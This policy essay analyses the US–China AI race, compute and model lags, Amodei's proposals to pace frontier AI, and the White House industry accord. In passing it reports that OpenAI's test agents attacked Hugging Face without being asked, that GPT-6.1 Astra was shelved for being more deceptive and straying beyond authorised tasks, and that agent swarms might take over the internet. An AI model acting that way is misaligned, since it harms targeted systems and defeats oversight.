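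Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take a similar view, writing more than a year after the evidence Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke used. They write that China doesn't "yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and worry that an American rush could change that. Besides losing control of AI, they see a risk that governments would automate decisions about nuclear weapons and start to fear a first strike. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even AGI could not make such a strike reliable. Karl Mueller answers in another chapter that leaders act on what they believe, so a false fear of being disarmed could be dangerous too.

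This view deserves considerable weight because it fits what the Chinese government publishes and funds. But a state could hide a project of this kind, at least for a while. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also say they want to build AGI, and they could race without government direction. And a government that wants AI throughout its economy needs strong models and many chips, so some of its spending would look the same whether or not it was racing to build AGI.

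If the view is right, pooling is less likely to set off an immediate Chinese sprint, because Beijing isn't watching the frontier as closely as Washington assumes. But the allies would have more to lose by provoking one. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that China is not racing for AGI and, if it isn't, a 30 per cent chance that an openly competitive allied project would prompt it to start. The project would then have a 21 per cent chance of starting an external race. In the 30 per cent of cases where China is already racing, the project could at most make it race harder.

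### How large the lead is

The lead looks enormous when measured in data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate the computing power of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. It puts the total at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, which Epoch published in November 2026, estimates that this is about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects Horinger to grow by about three-quarters by early 2028.

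The gap between the two countries' total AI compute is smaller than the gap between their biggest sites. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an estimate that the United States has about five times as much AI compute as China. These totals are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the US government lacks the customer records it would need to know how China uses its compute. China's official figures also can't be compared directly with one another. They put the country's capacity at 788 exaflops in June 2025 using 16-bit arithmetic, but the East Data West Compute target of 300 exaflops uses 32-bit arithmetic, on which the same chips score lower.

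Measured in released models, the lead is short. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind the first American model to match its score when Moonshot made it available through its own service on 23 October. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and Raschka calculated it at 93 days for 3 December. It grew only because time passed, and it will fall again when a Chinese company releases something better.

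Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds that downloadable models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which combines 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests with secret questions. The secret tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident. The measures also differ on the trend. The 17 tests show the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, while Raschka's figures show the gap shrinking since then, from 130 days for R1 to 95 and 64 for this year's two Kimi models.

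None of these comparisons quite measures China against the alliance, because they are between models that anyone can download and models that companies keep private.

### Why a large compute gap can mean a short model gap

A compute gap is a ratio, and a model gap is a length of time. To turn one into the other, we need to know how fast the leader is moving. Suppose that the effective compute behind leading models, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year. A developer with less of it is then behind by:

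lag in months = 12 × log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

A fivefold gap amounts to a lag of a little over eight months, and a fourteenfold gap, like the one between Horinger and Colossus 2, to about 14 months. A three-month lag needs a gap of only 1.8 times. This explains why a huge difference in chips shrinks to months, but not why Kimi was three months behind instead of eight.

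Several things could account for the difference. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, so their advantage in training may be smaller than their advantage in chips. Chinese developers learn from published research and from the outputs of American models. They can also rent chips instead of owning them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that there is no limit on how much computing power Chinese customers can rent from providers abroad, even on newer Nvidia chips that companies can't ship to China, and that no one outside the providers seems to know how much they rent.

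The controls have therefore probably given the alliance a much longer lead in compute than in models. The lead in models may grow if AI does more of the research. A company with five times the chips could run far more AI researchers at once, and a follower would gain less from copying a finished model if the leader already had a better one. The compute gap may predict the lead in 2028 better than the model gap does, but the model gap shows how much time the alliance would have today.

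### The case for using the time

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Asking for the means to slow down is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown. But many of the signatories build these systems, and few had an obvious commercial reason to sign.

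In September, Amodei gave two reasons to slow AI progress. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that agents OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

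He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, and finally their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. The second step would be a form of pooling that no allied agreement has attempted, because it would set a common speed. He notes that parts of it would be legally difficult without government help. Competition law is presumably one obstacle, since companies that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

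Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without giving up America's lead. If the alliance had a three-month lead and took an extra 12 months, China would reach the same capabilities nine months before the alliance unless something delayed China by at least that long. Slowing the frontier would delay China somewhat, because its developers would have less to copy. Tighter export controls might delay it more. It's hard to be confident that these delays would add up to nine months, and taking an extra two years would require a far longer delay.

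Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the proposal into principles for an American law, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A 90-day wait is almost exactly as long as the lead Raschka measured. The alliance could then wait a second time without falling behind only if it had rebuilt its lead in the meantime or if China also delayed. Amodei opposes a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also concedes that a company that is ahead speeds up the whole field, even if it hopes to lead by example.

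Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far too short for that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

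Lifland and Amodei agree that extra time would be valuable but disagree, much as Tegmark and Amodei do, about how much is needed. With a three-month lead, getting even the year Amodei wants would probably require some agreement with China. The White House has set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but it doesn't slow AI development in either country.

Critics attacked the proposals from several directions. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would use regulation to protect itself from competitors. The suspicion has some basis. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

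Sacks's objection fits the proposed audits and embedded evaluators better than the compulsory wait. Audits and evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so they could protect a leader. A compulsory wait mostly harms the leader, because its competitors can use the time to catch up. If Anthropic wanted a law to keep others out, it would do better to ask for audits without the wait.

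The other common objection is that a slowdown would help China, as Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. This objection is strongest if only American companies slow down and they do so for longer than their lead. A slowdown of a few weeks would leave them ahead, so the objection is weaker in that case.

### What companies did with it

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up revenue and publicity while Anthropic and Google were close behind or ahead. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the public waited at most about seven weeks for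 a new flagship model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was signed on 29 September, a day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, so it can't have caused that decision. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Their companies are to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for hacking systems they weren't meant to access. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and a board committee oversees both.

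This accord is more detailed than anything the allied governments have agreed. It also covers most of the leading developers, which an agreement between states doesn't. The companies promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, which might produce the common pass mark that the testing institutes lack. But the accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

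*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. Under the accord, a company that found a serious fault would have to decide by itself whether to delay, knowing that its competitors had promised to look for their own faults but not to delay if they found any.

Meanwhile, AI progress sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled person. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, compared with about every seven months in its early 2025 estimate, which was based on six years of models. METR also calculated from OpenAI's data that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base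 model predicts text, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

On these figures, the same lead in months now means a larger gap in capability. A model three months ahead can handle tasks about 35 per cent longer than its competitor can if the doubling time is seven months, and nearly 80 per cent longer if it is 3.6 months. A company that spends three months on a test also gives up more progress than before, so it may be more tempted to skip the test even if its lead has stayed the same.

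METR's evidence doesn't prove that companies became careless. They may be testing more thoroughly and still releasing better models, since AI can speed up safety work too, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But the pace is what we'd expect if companies were using very little of their lead to wait. So far, they have delayed one model by a few weeks, given outsiders some extra access and made a set of promises.

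It is also hard to trace any of that caution to the lead over China. Amodei's reasons for pacing were faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had bad test results. Either company might have acted the same way with a lead of one month or six.

### American companies as one another's rivals

The accord's signatories have competitors more immediate than China. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 one widely used index gave the same score, 53, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The three companies sell to the same businesses, and with those models none had a measurable lead over the others, so a company that waits can lose customers within weeks.

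Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the same index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, so capability alone doesn't make American companies the closer rivals. Its price may matter as much as its score, since it costs half as much to use as Opus 5.5. Chinese developers therefore put some of the same pressure on American developers as American developers put on each other, by competing for customers. An allied project that extended the lead in compute wouldn't remove that pressure while businesses were content with a slightly weaker model at half the price.

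Still, the American companies compete with one another for more of the same things than they do with Chinese companies. Karpf describes an outright race for market share and investors' money, and Amodei himself blames "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom. Safety policies that let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor does so also tie these companies' standards together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still have reason to release early if China stopped training frontier models, but they would have much less reason if the three merged, even with China three months behind.

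This rivalry can also spread good practices. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in a post that it was a great idea and "we will do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Matching a competitor's evaluators is easier than matching its delay, though, because hosting evaluators doesn't give others time to catch up, as delaying does.

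China seems to matter more when politicians consider binding rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that American companies use the threat of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation, so the race with China may do much of its damage by protecting the race among American companies. A longer allied lead would in principle weaken the companies' argument, but opponents of regulation still make it even though the United States already has several times China's compute. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's ideas were received coolly outside Anthropic, although Altman and Elon Musk had supported him in September.

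A pact between states does not ease the pressure between companies unless it binds the companies too. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce shared standards. Companies would join to win government business and keep their access to markets. The cartel would be meant to make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but the same incentives could support a common waiting period.

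The US government could impose a waiting period on all leading American developers without its allies' agreement. Allies could help stop companies from moving abroad to avoid it, and could refuse to buy models that hadn't gone through it. They could also make a longer wait possible by keeping their chipmaking machines out of China. But none of this would start until Congress or the White House wanted to limit the pace of development, and the administration has so far preferred to let companies set their own limits.
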